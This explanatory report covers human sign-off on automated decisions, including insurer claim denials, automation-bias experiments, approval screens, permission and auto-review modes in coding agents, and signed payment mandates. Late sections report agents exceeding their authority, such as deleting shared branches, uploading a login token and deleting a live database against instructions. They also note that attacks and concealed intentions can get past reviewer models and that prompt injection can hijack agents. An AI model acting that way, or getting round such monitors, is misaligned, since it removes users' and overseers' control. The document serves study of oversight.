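In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a system called PxDx at Cigna, an American health insurer. The system checked whether the diagnosis on a claim was one for which Cigna considered the test or treatment appropriate. If it wasn't, the system sent the claim to one of Cigna's doctors to deny. According to former employees, the doctors signed off the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One said he could submit 50 in about ten seconds.

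Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims in this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds per claim. At that speed, all the reviews would have taken about 100 hours. One doctor denied about 60,000 claims in one month, which would have taken around 20 hours.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was a simple sorting tool that used no AI and applied only to some low-cost tests and procedures. According to Cigna, the review didn't prevent anyone from getting care because it happened after treatment. The company also said the system helped it pay doctors faster by paying most claims automatically.

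This reply is partly persuasive, because a doctor who spends ten minutes on a denial may add nothing if it depends only on whether two codes match. But the file sometimes contains a good reason for an unusual test. ProPublica described a patient who was billed about $350 for a vitamin D test. He appealed, and an independent reviewer overturned the denial. Cigna had expected only about 5 per cent of patients to appeal, so most mistakes of this kind would have gone uncorrected.

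Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. Their insurance plans required a medical director to decide whether care was medically necessary. In March 2025, the judge dismissed some claims but allowed others to continue, finding it plausible that Cigna had broken the plans' terms by letting an algorithm decide instead. Because the ruling only addressed whether the case could go ahead, it didn't establish what Cigna's doctors had done.

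A California law, SB 1120, has since 1 January 2025 required a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to make any decision to refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. The professional must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Insurers may still use software to help, and the law doesn't stop them from approving claims automatically.

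Requiring a person to review denials seems sensible, because a wrong denial harms a patient who may not know how to challenge it, while a wrong approval costs the insurer some money. But the law sets no minimum review time, so to detect another case of reviews averaging 1.2 seconds, regulators would need records of what doctors opened and how long they spent.

The Cigna and foreclosure cases show that sign-off can fail hundreds of thousands of times while every file appears to have an approval. They can't show how often sign-off fails in general. They became public because employees talked or lawyers questioned the people who signed, and reviewers who do the job properly rarely make the news.

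### Too many decisions or too little review

An approval can be too broad. The regulator found that nobody at Uber considered the individual drivers its software deactivated, although someone had presumably approved the rules and may have studied them carefully. Under a rule about low ratings, a driver could be deactivated even if passengers had marked him down because of a fault in the app.

An approval can also have the right scope and still be worthless as a review. Each foreclosure affidavit concerned one borrower, one loan and one sum, so it was as narrow as a payment code under dynamic linking, but the signer hadn't checked those details.

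Cigna's doctors reportedly approved dozens of denials with one action, without looking at the files. Requiring a separate click for each claim would have stopped the batch approvals, but it wouldn't have made the doctors review the files. A doctor could still have clicked 50 times in a minute without learning anything about the patients.

Conversely, one click can finish a proper review of many cases. If a doctor had read 50 files and marked her decision on each, it would hardly matter that she submitted them together. American rules on controlled drugs allow something similar for one patient's prescriptions.

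The remedy therefore depends on what is wrong with the approval. Narrower terms or a fresh decision for each case can fix an approval that covers too much. A reviewer who doesn't examine the cases needs more time, better information, or a manager who won't punish her for disagreeing. These remedies can conflict, because splitting one broad approval into hundreds of small ones leaves less time for each. If nobody is going to read the small ones, an openly broad approval with tight limits is at least a more accurate record of what the person did.

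### Why general consent does not replace a review

Companies often ask people to agree to automated processing when they open an account. If the consent is explicit, Article 22 of the GDPR can allow a company to make decisions using software alone, but an applicant who consents in January can't have considered the reasons for a refusal in June.

The applicant's consent also can't serve as a review, because she is only agreeing to how the bank will treat her, and a reviewer has to take responsibility for the bank's decision. Similarly, a borrower couldn't make an unread affidavit true by agreeing in her mortgage contract that the lender needn't check it. The court also relies on the affidavit, and she can't waive the court's interest in accurate evidence.

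Some rules apply even when the person consents to automation. SB 1120 has no exception for patients who agreed to automated denials, and the AI Act has none for travellers who agreed to face recognition. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states must put into national law by 2 December 2026, requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account. Ponce Del Castillo (2026), in *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe's Digital Safeguards*, describes the directive's protections as additional to those of the GDPR. Drivers who depend on an app for their income may have little freedom to refuse consent, which is a good reason not to make the protection depend on it.

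However, requiring a person for every decision causes delays. Some borrowers would rather have an answer in a minute than wait two days for a person who will probably reach the same result as the software. The contract and consent exceptions allow these automated decisions, and they seem reasonable if a mistake is easy to reverse and a competent person will answer the complaint.

Suppose a landlord asks an AI agent to handle applications for a flat overnight and to refuse anyone whose credit score is below a certain figure. The agent refuses a woman whose score is low because the credit agency has confused her with someone else. The landlord approved the rule and all the applicants agreed to automated processing, but no person has decided on her application. If the law requires a person to decide each refusal, the agent should have held her application until the landlord could review it.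 It could still have invited other applicants to a viewing in the meantime.

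## Experiments on whether approvers notice errors

Experiments with planted errors can show how often reviewers let mistakes through, which the foreclosure and Cigna cases can't. Experimenters can also give two groups the same cases with different screens, or ask one group for approval more often than the other, and compare the results.

### Automation bias in flight simulators

Much of the early work on automation bias comes from aviation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared error rates in a simulated flight task with and without a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. Aviation Today (2000) reports that the participants were 80 student volunteers and that those who had only the flight instruments did far better than those who also had the computer.

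People who rely on such a computer make two kinds of error. In an omission error, the person misses a problem that the computer didn't warn about. In a commission error, the person follows a wrong recommendation from the computer even though other information contradicts it. Ana would make an omission error if her agent didn't mention that the €60 order now cost €66 and she approved it without looking at the total.

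In another experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, training people about automation bias reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors. Two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to make either kind of error. The crew result is discouraging for the EU's rule that two people must confirm a face match, although that rule requires the two people to check separately, while the crews worked together.

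The students had little reason to care about a simulated aircraft, but Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots. Telling the pilots they would be accountable for their performance had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. This doesn't prove that the feeling made them careful, since careful pilots may be more likely to report it. Pilots also tended to "remember" cues that had never appeared, so an approver's later account of what she checked is unreliable.

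### Habituation to prompts

Habituation means that people respond less to a prompt the more often they see it. Security researchers studied it in phones and browsers long before agents began asking for approval, and *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) summarises three of these studies. One from 2012 found that few people paid attention to, or understood, the permission screens shown when they installed a phone app. A 2010 field experiment found that people accept a consent dialog with little thought if it resembles familiar boilerplate. But a 2013 field study found that the effectiveness of browser warnings depended strongly on their design, so people don't ignore every prompt.

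Most experiments with AI agents are too short to show habituation. The best long-run evidence among the recent studies comes from records of real work. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the second half. Reviewers also wrote about a fifth fewer comments per review by the end. Over the same months, approval of code written by humans in the same projects fell, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything.

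Yu and colleagues didn't measure code quality. Developers updated the agents during the study, and if the code improved, approving more of it would have been reasonable. The decline in comments makes habituation more plausible, but reviewers also have less to say about better code. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that people may also keep approving because they are tired or need to get on with their work, rather than because they trust the agent more.

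### Professionals advised by a biased AI

Reviewers can also fail to correct a machine even when they don't defer to it. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, most of them at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some used a generic system that discriminated, and others used one designed to be fair.

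The professionals were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight didn't prevent the generic system's discrimination. The fair system reduced gender bias in the decisions but not nationality bias. EU Policy Lab (2025), a Commission team, concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient and may even perpetuate discrimination.

EU Policy Lab (2024) had reported earlier that the overseers largely ignored the AI's advice. This is consistent with the later result, since people who give little weight to any advice will treat good and bad advice alike. But it suggests that automation bias wasn't the main problem. These professionals might even have passed a test that counted how often they overruled the software, while still letting the discrimination continue.

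Discrimination is also hard to detect one case at a time. A reviewer can spot a wrong sum on one invoice, but refusing one foreign applicant may look reasonable until somebody compares 200 decisions.

### Approving the plan or each step

A user can review an AI agent's plan before the work starts or approve each step as it comes. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) compared these options in an experiment with 248 online participants. An agent wrote a plan for each of six everyday tasks and then carried it out in a simulation. One group could edit the plan, a second could approve or correct each step, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither.

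Three of the six original plans had flaws. Participants said whether they trusted each plan, and the two groups that couldn't edit the plans judged about half of them correctly. Someone who trusted every plan would have got the same score. At least 90 per cent of each of these groups trusted the flawed plan for booking a television repair.

Editing the plans did not reliably help. It improved one plan, in which the agent had put two currency trades in a single step and so carried out only one of them. Both trades were carried out for 10 to 13 per cent of the people who could edit this plan, and for none of those who had to accept it. But people also edited the three plans that were already perfect, and on average made them worse.

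Approving each step helped most with a trip to Japan. The plan was good, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. The success rate was 3 to 6 per cent without step-by-step approval and 22 to 23 per cent with it. Even when people could correct every action, more than three-quarters ended up with the wrong trip.

Across all six tasks, the agent succeeded 54 per cent of the time with no user involvement and 56 per cent when users took part in both stages. The difference was not statistically significant, and the extra involvement was more mentally demanding.

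The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model far weaker than current ones, so its success rates are a poor guide to how today's agents perform. The participants' misplaced trust in plausible plans is more likely to persist, because a better agent may make fewer mistakes, but ones that are harder to spot. The Japan task also shows why approving a plan isn't enough to authorise everything that follows, since the plan was correct and the bad choice came later.

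In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) tested a compromise between checking every step and checking only at the end. Their software chose a few points at which the agent should stop and ask, weighing the time a check takes against the time the user would lose redoing work after an error. In an experiment with 48 people, 39 preferred these intermediate checks to a single check at the end, and the average task took 13.54 per cent less time. However, the quickest schedule isn't necessarily the safest, because some errors, such as sending an e-mail to the wrong person, may be impossible to undo.

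### What the approval screen shows

Hossain and colleagues tested how the information on an approval screen affects decisions. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, so the request looks harmless unless the user knows where the file's contents came from.

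Eighty unpaid volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

| Screen | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Description plus exact details, such as the file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
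| Exact details, the user's original instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence of approving | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Volunteers using the simplest screen approved more than half of the requests they should have refused. Most of the improvement came from giving them more facts. Rearranging the same facts may have helped further, but with only 20 people per screen, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. The rearranged screen made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of earlier steps.

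This suggests that "Pay €20 to Grocer B?" is a poor prompt for Ana. A better one would add that she has approved only a €60 order from Grocer A and that this payment would be for a second purchase.

More information can also make people too confident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of the logs in which agents record their steps. People missed errors in the ordinary logs. A redesigned display increased their confidence, especially when they were wrong. This may be because it showed green ticks beside requirements that the system had incorrectly marked as met.

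In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) found similar overconfidence among 36 people who worked with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct, visibly failed its checks, or had a defect that the checks didn't detect. Participants readily noticed the visible failures, but they often missed the undetected defects while feeling highly confident, even when they had done some checks of their own. Approval by a user who has done some checking can therefore be as uninformed as approval by someone who approves immediately.

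Software can sometimes use the same evidence without waiting for a person. Hossain and colleagues also built a monitor that blocked actions when it detected a violation or lacked the evidence to decide. In tests with one small agent, it reduced the share of malicious runs that ended in a forbidden action from 43.3 to 5.0 per cent, but also reduced the number of legitimate tasks completed from 104 to 100 out of 120. The monitor needs a complete and trustworthy record of what the agent did, which a real collection of apps may not provide.

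### Asking less often

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) varied how often an agent asked for approval. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised the agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages.

One group approved or refused each action. In a second group, a model let eight harmless actions through and asked participants about the other ten, including all seven that went too far. A third group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

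People who saw all 18 requests blocked about 60 per cent of the excessive actions, and those who saw only ten blocked 54 per cent. Removing harmless requests didn't make people noticeably better at judging the rest. This is evidence against a simple fatigue theory, but 18 requests in a short session probably wouldn't tire anyone.

The group with standing rules blocked only about 40 per cent of excessive actions, mainly because its members rarely decided in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and later approved two-thirds of the excessive actions that the assistant asked about. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, a person approved 133 and an "allow" rule permitted the other 15.

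The 133 may not all have been mistakes. Yan counted an action as excessive if the assigned task didn't require it, but a user can change her mind and decide she wants travel insurance. Everyone in the third group whom the assistant asked about calling the airport to confirm a flight said yes. If they understood the request, their approval simply extended the agent's task.

The four categories were also very broad. "Never spend money" would have blocked an airport ride that the user had asked for, so "ask" was a sensible answer. People might have found it easier to commit to a rule that named a shop, a maximum sum and an end date. Yan's experiment shows that people hesitate to write broad standing rules, but it doesn't test the narrower kind of mandate that would cover Ana's weekly groceries.

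### An illustrative calculation

Suppose an agent sends a reviewer 200 requests, four of them wrong, and she catches half of the wrong ones. Now suppose software selects 20 of the requests for her to review, including three of the wrong ones, and lets the other 180 go ahead. With more time for each request, she catches 90 per cent of the errors she sees. These numbers are invented, and the catch rates are averages over many such batches.

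| | Review all 200 | Review 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong requests that she sees | 4 | 3 |
| Share that she catches | 50% | 90% |
| Errors caught | 2 | 2.7 |
| Errors that go through | 2 | 1.3 |

With selective review, the approver reads a tenth as many requests, and 0.7 fewer errors get through per batch. But the fourth wrong request now always gets through, whereas she used to have a 50% chance of stopping it.

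This is a good exchange if all errors are equally costly, but a bad one if the fourth costs more than 2.4 times as much as each of the others. For example, if three errors would each waste €100 and the fourth would send €10,000 to a fraudster, she should go back to reading everything, or the software should hold every large payment, whether or not it looks suspicious.

The result also depends on the two assumptions about selective review. She will catch more errors than before only if her catch rate on the 20 requests exceeds two-thirds. And if the software selects only two of the wrong requests, she will catch 1.8 errors even at a 90 per cent catch rate, fewer than by reading all 200.

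A rise from 50 to 90 per cent is optimistic. Volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment caught 45 per cent of the forbidden requests with the simplest screen and about 76 per cent with the best one. At those rates, full review would catch 1.8 errors and selective review 2.3. Yan's results suggest that the better screen would matter more than the shorter queue, at least until the reviewer gets tired. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues for a limit by comparing a system that sends a person five actions a day to approve with one that sends five hundred. It argues that a malicious request is easier to miss among the five hundred, but its results come from modelling, not from observing people.

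### Two conclusions from weak review

These findings are a reason not to treat a click as strong authority. If people approve more than half of the forbidden requests on an ordinary screen, a company can't assume that someone who clicked "approve" knew what would happen. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) similarly argues that if approvals are a formality, an agent is in practice more autonomous than its settings indicate.

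The same findings are also a reason not to require human approval for every action. If reviewers miss half the errors, each extra request adds less safety than it seems to, but it still takes time and may make people careless about the next one. This favours the approach in the trading rules, which involve a person only for orders outside the limits.

Neither conclusion supports open-ended permission. Imperfect reviewers still stopped many bad actions, and dropping the approval step without adding limits would lose that protection. Someone who skims 200 small requests may also skim one large mandate, so a mandate should be short enough to read.

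### Professionals who answer for their decisions

Most of these participants had little to lose. Those in the study by He and colleagues earned a bonus of five pence for each correct result, and Yan's participants supervised an assistant that had no access to their real accounts. An accountant who could lose her job might check more carefully. She would also know her suppliers and could phone a colleague if a payment looked odd.

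But reviewing as part of a job can make people worse at it as well as better. Professionals signed foreclosure affidavits without reading them, for example. Jobs can reward speed, and a 20-minute laboratory session can't reproduce the effect of approving similar invoices every day for three years.

Errors are also much more common in most experiments than at work. Half of the requests in the study by Hossain and colleagues were forbidden, so participants had good reason to be suspicious. In the illustrative calculation, only 2 per cent were wrong. People who rarely see an error may stop looking for one, and would then catch a smaller share of errors at work than in experiments.

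The way participants give approval may also differ. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people watched a video of an agent at work. Letting the video play counted as approval, and skipping it counted as disagreement. This reasonably tests whether someone stops an agent in time, but it is weaker evidence about a manager who has to sign a payment before it goes out.

An employer could learn more by testing its own reviewers at work. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* proposes mixing materially incorrect test requests in with the real ones and blocking the test requests from taking effect. The employer can then see whether reviewers still notice errors after months of routine approvals.

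Such a test needs many planted errors to be informative. If a reviewer caught 18 out of 20, her measured catch rate would be 90 per cent, but her true rate could plausibly be from about 68 to 99 per cent. The low end is barely above two-thirds, the catch rate at which selective review starts to catch more errors than reading everything.

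## How deployed AI agents request and reuse approvals

The software determines when an agent stops to ask for approval and how long the answer applies, which affects how many requests a reviewer has to read. A user can usually approve an action once, approve similar actions for the rest of the session, save a rule for the future, approve a plan, or let the agent run without asking.

Of the 21 agent systems that Wang and colleagues examined in April 2026, 16 let users set boundaries, such as the folders an agent may change, and 14 accept written rules, compared with the 15 that ask for approval while running. The count relies on public documentation and doesn't show how many people use each option. It has also aged quickly. Wang and colleagues found no product that trusted a model alone to judge whether an action was safe, but Claude Code and Codex, two widely used programming agents, can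 now both send requests to a second model instead of the user. (People can still set limits on both agents, so the finding may survive on a narrow reading.)

### From one command to a saved rule

Claude Code comes from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. In its Manual mode, it stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Suppose it wants to run "npm test", a command that starts a project's automatic tests. The user can choose from four answers:

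- yes
- yes, and don't ask again for commands that begin with "npm test"
- yes, and switch to auto mode
- no

The first answer is a single-act approval. The second is a standing approval, which Claude Code saves as a rule for later sessions in the same repository (the folder holding a project's code and history). The third runs the command and lets another AI model review later commands. The answers are one line apart on the screen, so a user in a hurry can easily approve much more than she needs to.

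Permission to edit files ends with the session. If a user approves both file edits and test runs for repeated use one afternoon, then starts a new session in Manual mode the next morning, the agent will ask again before editing files but not before running tests.

Anthropic offers to save a rule only if the prompt can show everything the rule would allow. This is sensible, but the rule matches the wording of a command, and "npm test" runs whatever tests the project contains when it is run. If a colleague rewrites the tests next month, the old rule still applies. A digest of the tests, like the one for the quiz questions in the UT Austin slides, would detect the change.

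Users also write rules that are far too broad. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's internal users of Codex, the company's programming agent, had allowed every command that begins with "python". Such a command can run almost any program, so the rule gives Codex open-ended permission. One settings file let Codex start another copy of itself with no restrictions and no approval prompts.

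Software can also record an approval the user didn't intend. Claude Code lets users add a comment when they answer a prompt. In versions before 2.1.235, pressing Shift+Tab in the comment field of a file prompt approved the action for the rest of the session and discarded the comment. A user typing a reason for refusing could apparently have approved the action instead.

### Approving a plan

In plan mode, Claude Code explores a project and writes a plan, but normally edits nothing until the user approves the plan. Users can change the plan first or send it back. When they approve it, they also choose whether to review each edit or switch to auto mode.

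The permission mode a person chooses when approving a plan matters as much as the plan, because it determines which later actions run without a prompt. Two people can approve the same plan, and one will see every edit while the other may see none. When actions run without a prompt, a good plan can still end in a bad choice, as in the Japan task set by He and colleagues.

### When another model reviews the request

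According to Anthropic, auto mode is now the default for most interactive Claude Code sessions. A second model, the classifier, reviews many of the actions that would otherwise need the user's approval. Most file reads and edits in the project's folder skip this review. By default, the classifier blocks actions such as releasing software to customers, deleting cloud storage in bulk and sending sensitive data to outsiders. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

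The user can clear some blocks by typing her approval in the chat. She has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, "you can force-push" doesn't let the agent overwrite a project's shared history unless she also names the branch. Her approval covers one action unless she says it is a standing approval. A prohibition such as "don't push" lasts until she lifts it, even if the agent decides the reason for it no longer applies.

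These defaults would suit Ana's shopping, because her approval of the €60 order wouldn't cover a repeat, while "buy nothing from Grocer B" would remain in force. But the classifier rereads the conversation at each check and doesn't store the prohibition as a rule. If Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space, it can remove the message that contained the prohibition, and the classifier will no longer see it. Anthropic recommends a saved rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

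Codex normally works in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can connect to the internet. It has to ask before it does anything outside those limits. Under the option described in OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a separate reviewer agent answers these requests. If the reviewer refuses one, the user can approve a single retry of that exact action. The approval doesn't cover similar actions, which makes it about as narrow as a payment code. The reviewer can still refuse the retry if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

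Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Codex carried out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox. Manual approval would have interrupted people for each of the other 720, but the reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. After the refusals, Codex found a safer method in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

### What a scheduled run inherits

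Both agents can also start work on a schedule, when the user may be asleep.

| Scheduled work | Which earlier approvals apply | What happens when an action needs approval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code task on the user's computer | Her "always allow" answers for that task and her general saved rules | The run waits for her answer |
| Claude Code task in Anthropic's cloud | The saved instructions don't count as approval of any action | The classifier allows or blocks most actions, and the run waits for her in some cases |
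| Codex automation | Saved rules for particular commands | The action fails if the sandbox doesn't allow it |

For tasks on the user's own computer, Anthropic suggests running a new task once while watching it and choosing "always allow" at each prompt. Later runs skip most of those prompts. This quickly turns interactive approvals into standing ones, but the user sees only the actions that the first run happened to need. The user can review and revoke the saved approvals on the task's page, which is useful because in April Wang and colleagues found only two systems with any way to narrow permissions after granting them.

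A late run can also use an approval at a time the user didn't expect. If her computer sleeps through a scheduled run, the app makes one catch-up run when the computer wakes, so a task set for 9 a.m. may start at 11 p.m. Anthropic suggests putting a time limit in the task's instructions, but that limit only influences what the model tries to do, whereas Claude Code itself enforces saved rules.

For cloud tasks, Anthropic states unusually clearly that the saved prompt "can't act as approval or consent for actions during the run". The user stored the prompt earlier, so it isn't a live answer from her. But by default, the run can still use every outside service she has connected, including to send or change things, and its messages go out under her name. The classifier mostly determines how the agent may use this access.

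The way an agent requests approval can change after a user sets up a task. In April and May 2026, Anthropic described cloud tasks as running without permission prompts. By November, each task started in auto mode and could stop for an answer. This change added oversight, but another update could reduce it, and the user might not notice.

OpenAI's *Automations*, as it stood in May 2026, describes scheduled Codex runs that use the approval policy "never" if the user's organisation permits it. Under this policy, Codex never asks for approval, so any action that needs something the sandbox doesn't allow fails. If the user has given Codex full access, it can change files, run commands and use the internet without asking anyone. Organisations can forbid the policy, in which case automations follow the approval settings of the user's chosen mode. OpenAI's release notes mention a fix that made automations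 respect that mode, so the details may differ between versions.

Consumer products have scheduled tasks too. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* gives the example of checking a user's Gmail every hour for delivered packages. The user can let ChatGPT send notifications, but that permission doesn't allow it to buy anything. Ana could use a task like this to learn that Grocer A has olive oil on offer, then place the order herself. When OpenAI launched an agent in ChatGPT in July 2025, it said the agent would ask before consequential actions such as purchases. If the same rule applied to scheduled purchases, an order due at three in the morning would have to wait until Ana woke up.

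When an agent needs approval and the user is away, ending the task is the safest response if a mistake would be permanent, but it can waste a night's work. Pausing the task keeps the work, though the facts may change before the user answers. If Ana's agent asks about a €60 order at midnight and she approves it at eight the next morning, the agent should check the price again before paying. Letting a second model decide avoids both delays, but then no person has approved the action.

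### How often users accept prompts

Anthropic reported in a March 2026 engineering post that Claude Code users accept 93 per cent of permission prompts. The company sells Claude Code and used this figure to introduce auto mode, which removes most of the prompts. The figure is still useful, but it has two very different possible explanations.

An approval rate can't distinguish a careful user from a careless one unless somebody knows which requests were bad. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests and seven are bad. A user who reads them all and refuses those seven accepts 93 per cent. A user who reads none and refuses seven at random has the same approval rate, but on average stops only about one in 14 of the bad requests.

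The reviewer model in Codex accepts even more, about 99 per cent of requests. A model doesn't get tired, so the high rate needn't reflect fatigue, but a model that reviewed poorly could produce the same rate. Trębacz and colleagues therefore tested the reviewer separately on invented cases in which an agent was overeager, for example by making an irreversible change, and it refused 90.3 per cent of them. This second figure is much better evidence of the quality of the review, though both come from the company that sells the product.

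Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how interactive use of Claude Code changed with experience among people who had signed up since September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions gave the agent full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and the share rose to over 40 per cent by around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users.

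Anthropic infers that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong. The rise in interruptions supports this, because people who had stopped paying attention would presumably interrupt less. But an agent whose steps nobody checks beforehand may also give its user more reasons to interrupt. People who distrusted the agent may also have quit long before their 750th session. Users can interrupt only while they are watching, so these figures don't justify giving an agent the same freedom when it runs unattended overnight.

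Later data may be even harder to interpret. Auto mode is now the default, so many people will use it because they never changed the setting. A rise in automatic approval could then reflect Anthropic's choice of default more than users' trust.

### Whether agents stay within their authority

The same engineering post lists cases in which Claude went too far while trying to finish a task. It deleted shared branches of a project after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computer cluster and tried to change a live database. When Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real actions of this kind, it missed 17 per cent. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 8 to 30 per cent.

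In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database. Wang and colleagues attribute the deletion to settings that let the agent write to live systems during development work. According to press reports at the time, the customer had also told the agent not to make any changes. A careful human contractor would have followed that instruction, but nothing in the software enforced it.

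OpenAI's reviewer makes mistakes too. It missed some of the invented cases, and Trębacz and colleagues found that deliberate attacks could sometimes mislead it into approving commands the user hadn't approved. They warn against treating the reviewer as a guarantee of security.

None of this gives a general error rate, because companies choose which incidents to publish, and an agent that exceeds its authority without causing damage may never be counted. A reviewer at the sandbox boundary also misses whatever happens inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues add that a model deliberately hiding its intentions could submit a request that looked harmless.

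These cases are another reason for someone other than the agent to enforce the limits of a standing approval, as brokers do under the US market access rule.

### Why a setting does not satisfy a legal requirement

A permission setting controls whether an agent stops to ask for approval. The action determines whether the law requires a person's approval, and whose. If a company's bookkeeper chooses "always allow" for a tool that pays suppliers, her agent can call the tool at night without asking. But the bank may still require a new authentication code, and the bookkeeper may not have had the authority to approve large payments.

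According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the Codex app can show a request as "Approved" when the reviewer model let it through and no person made a decision. That label doesn't satisfy a rule that requires a doctor's signature or a designated trader's authorisation.

Codex can log whether a user or a configuration setting approved an action, which is close to the distinction Gervais wants records to make. Companies have to turn on the export of these logs. OpenAI uses them in security investigations to compare what the user asked for, what the agent did and who approved it. A log could prove that nobody answered a prompt, but not that a user who answered had read it.

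Anthropic adjusts its defaults for some regulated customers. In organisations that use its configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, Claude Code normally starts in Manual mode, though users can switch to auto mode. Manual mode also doesn't guarantee a proper review. A health insurer could make its software pause for a doctor's approval before every denial and still break California's SB 1120 if the doctor clicked "yes" each time without considering the patient's history.

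## Signed records of what a user approved

Codex can log whether a person or a setting approved an action, but a shop that receives an agent's order can't read that log. Google, Mastercard and others have therefore designed signed records of what the user approved, which the agent can present when it buys something.

A digital signature is a code that software computes from a record and a secret key, which only the signer should hold. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the record was signed with that secret key and has not changed since.

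Suppose Ana digitally signs the terms "Grocer A, up to €65" and her agent keeps the record. If the agent changes 65 to 650, the signature no longer matches, and the shop can refuse the order. If the terms are intact, the shop or her bank can check the order against them without contacting her or trusting the agent. They still need to know that the signing key is hers, so someone they trust, such as her card issuer, has to vouch for it.

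### Buying with the user present

In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open set of rules for signed records of what a user approved. As of August 2026, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two kinds of these records, called mandates. The agent shows the merchant the Checkout Mandate, which covers what the user is buying. It shows the Payment Mandate, which covers the payment, to the credential provider, the company that supplies the card details (for example, a digital wallet).

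Each mandate can be open or closed. A user who signs a closed mandate approves one finished order at a fixed price. An open mandate sets limits for orders that don't exist yet.

AP2's *Flow Examples* sets out the steps for a user who is at the screen:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs the checkout, which lists the items and the total.
2. The agent drafts both closed mandates and sends them to a "trusted surface", a screen that no AI model controls.
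3. The user reads the order there and authenticates, for example with a fingerprint. The trusted surface then signs both mandates on her behalf.
4. The agent takes the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a payment token.
5. The agent gives the token and the Checkout Mandate to the merchant, which compares the mandate with the current basket.
6. The merchant's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout and processes the payment. The merchant and the processor each return a signed receipt.

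Both mandates contain a digest of the merchant's signed checkout. If Grocer A replaced Ana's olive oil with a cheaper brand at the same total price, the digest would change and her approval would no longer match. Dynamic linking would not detect this swap. Neither check can stop the shop from packing the wrong bottle afterwards.

### Buying after the user has left

AP2 requires the agent to repeat back what it thinks the user wants it to buy before she leaves. She confirms this on the trusted surface, which signs an open Checkout Mandate and an open Payment Mandate. These contain her limits and the agent's public key, so a thief who copied them couldn't use them without the agent's secret key. AP2 also recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish the task.

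When the agent later finds a suitable order, it drafts closed mandates for it and signs them with its own key. It then presents the open and closed mandates together. The merchant checks the order against the open Checkout Mandate, and the credential provider checks the payment against the open Payment Mandate. A card network may check the payment too. The records therefore show that the user approved the limits and the agent chose the order, which is the distinction Gervais asks for.

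Merchants and credential providers must run these checks in ordinary code, even if they use AI models for other work. If the code doesn't recognise a type of limit, the check must fail. A merchant can also send the order back for the user to approve in person. This resembles the trading rule that an order outside an algorithm's limits needs a new decision.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* treats every AI model as a potential attacker. It assumes nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which text an agent reads, such as on a web page, gives it new instructions. A hijacked agent could still buy something useless, but only within the limits the merchant and the credential provider enforce.

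However, the protocol lets one company play several or all of the roles. A company that runs the agent, stores the card and supplies the trusted surface would be checking its own agent's payments.

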